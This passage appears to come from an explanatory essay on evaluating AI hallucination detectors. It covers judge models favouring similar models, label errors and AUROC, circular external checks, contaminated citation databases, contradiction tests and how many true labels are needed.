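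Goel and colleagues found that, across 39 models, every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this bias may grow as judges improve.

Kim and colleagues describe how this happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge and a weaker model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct, which inflates the weaker model's score. If a stronger model answers correctly where the judge's own answer is wrong, the judge marks the correct answer wrong. This biases the evaluation against any model or detector better than the judge.

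Verspoor's objection to the semantic entropy study bears on how that method compares with self-evaluation. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* reports that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers about 10 percent more accurately than earlier approaches, such as asking a model to check its own work. In OpenHalDet, where the grader compared each answer with a reference answer, self-evaluation did better than semantic entropy. The models and questions also differed, so the grader may not be the cause. Still, a method's advantage over other methods is hard to trust until it also shows up with labels from another source.

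Random labelling errors do less harm than shared ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) calls AUROC noisy but unbiased if the label errors are independent of the detector's scores. That seems too generous, because random mislabelling mixes the two groups and pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose 20% of the entities labelled hallucinated are in fact correct, 10% of those labelled correct are in fact hallucinated, and a detector's true AUROC is 0.90. Then

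measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) × (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.78

The formula lowers every detector's score in the same way, so the better detector still scores higher. But errors that the labelling model shares with one of the detectors can change the ranking. An AUROC of 0.78 from independent labels may therefore be a better guide than 0.95 from labels made by a model closely related to the detector.

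Researchers often use model-made labels because human ones are expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests automatic judges of code on 54 cases. People scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 cases labelled the other 39, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness. All of its agents and judges also belong to one model family. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat a judge's output as the truth or correct it informally. The paper proposes using the judge's measured rates of true and false positives instead. An evaluator can similarly correct a hallucination rate for a detector's known mistakes.

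### External checks can be circular too

Critics of self-evaluation usually recommend an external check, but many external checks use a language model. The model that labelled entities for Obeso and colleagues' probes had web search, yet it still labelled some passages that weren't in the text and missed about a fifth of the planted errors. A check like this isn't limited to what the model remembers, but it is still subject to the model's mistakes in reading and selection.

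The sources can also share the model's errors. Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training text among the causes of hallucination. If dozens of websites repeat a newspaper's misprint that Jon Fosse won his Nobel Prize in 2021, a model may learn the wrong year from them, and a search that finds the same sites may seem to confirm it. The official prize records would show the correct year, because they don't draw on those websites.

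Names that language models invent make this worse when they enter the sources that checkers use. For example, authors may copy an invented reference until Google Scholar lists it, or someone may register an invented package name. Later models may train on those papers or that code, and a probe will then also classify the invented name as familiar.

The formula for approvals also applies to a contaminated database. Suppose 20% of references are invented and a database contains 98% of the real ones. If it contains none of the invented ones, every reference the checker approves is real. If it contains 10% of them, 2.5% of the approved references are invented. That figure is low, but the invented references that are approved are probably the ones models repeat most often, because those have the most chances of being copied.

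Other external checks are independent of the model but don't measure whether an entity exists. For example, a program might give each citation 100 points and deduct some for an old source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. It uses no language model, and its rules are open to inspection. A small simulation of such a program accepted all 100 citations in a set that people had verified. In a second run, on about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated citations, it rejected 19, all of them fabricated. Its precision was therefore 100%, but it accepted the other 33 fabricated citations, so its recall was only 37%.

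The program detected signs of a disreputable source, which many fabricated references lack. A fabricated health claim attributed to a respectable-looking site would keep most of its points. If 20% of citations were fabricated, these approval rates would leave 14% fabricated among those accepted, compared with 5.3% for the self-checking model in the first example. The 14% figure may be too low, because the fabricated citations were written by hand and the rules targeted conspicuous misinformation. A rule that looks up the title in a catalogue would do much better, because it tests whether the cited work exists.

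### What breaks the circle

An editor can find some errors without labels by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one, and the editor can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share an error.

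For entities, the editor could check for contradictions by asking in separate sessions whether a man was born in 1936 and whether he was born in 1937. But a model that consistently accepts the wrong year and rejects the right one passes this test. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs of true and false statements, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The contradictions expose those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 can't be told apart from correct agreement. Counting contradictions therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, which can be far below the actual number for models that have learned to answer consistently.

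To measure how often a checker approves invented entities, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with labels that the model didn't produce. These might come from a package registry, court records or a person who has read the source. The labels have to cover entities the model itself wrote, because a model may easily reject planted errors while accepting its own. The evaluator can then measure the two approval rates in the formula. With those rates, an editor can use the checker on new text without looking everything up. Probes trained on web-search labels work on the same principle.

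This takes a fair number of labels. If a checker approves 20 of 100 invented entities, the margin of error on its approval rate is about eight percentage points. In the example with 20% invented entities, the share of inventions among approved entities could be anywhere from 3% to 7%. The evaluator would have to label about 500 entities to find 100 invented ones in that text, and about 5,000 in a text where only 2% are invented.

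Verdicts from another model can reduce the number of true labels needed. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut that number by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

The evaluator also has to measure the approval rate again when the subject changes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new collections of claims. Approval rates measured on software packages may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model approves court cases it has invented.
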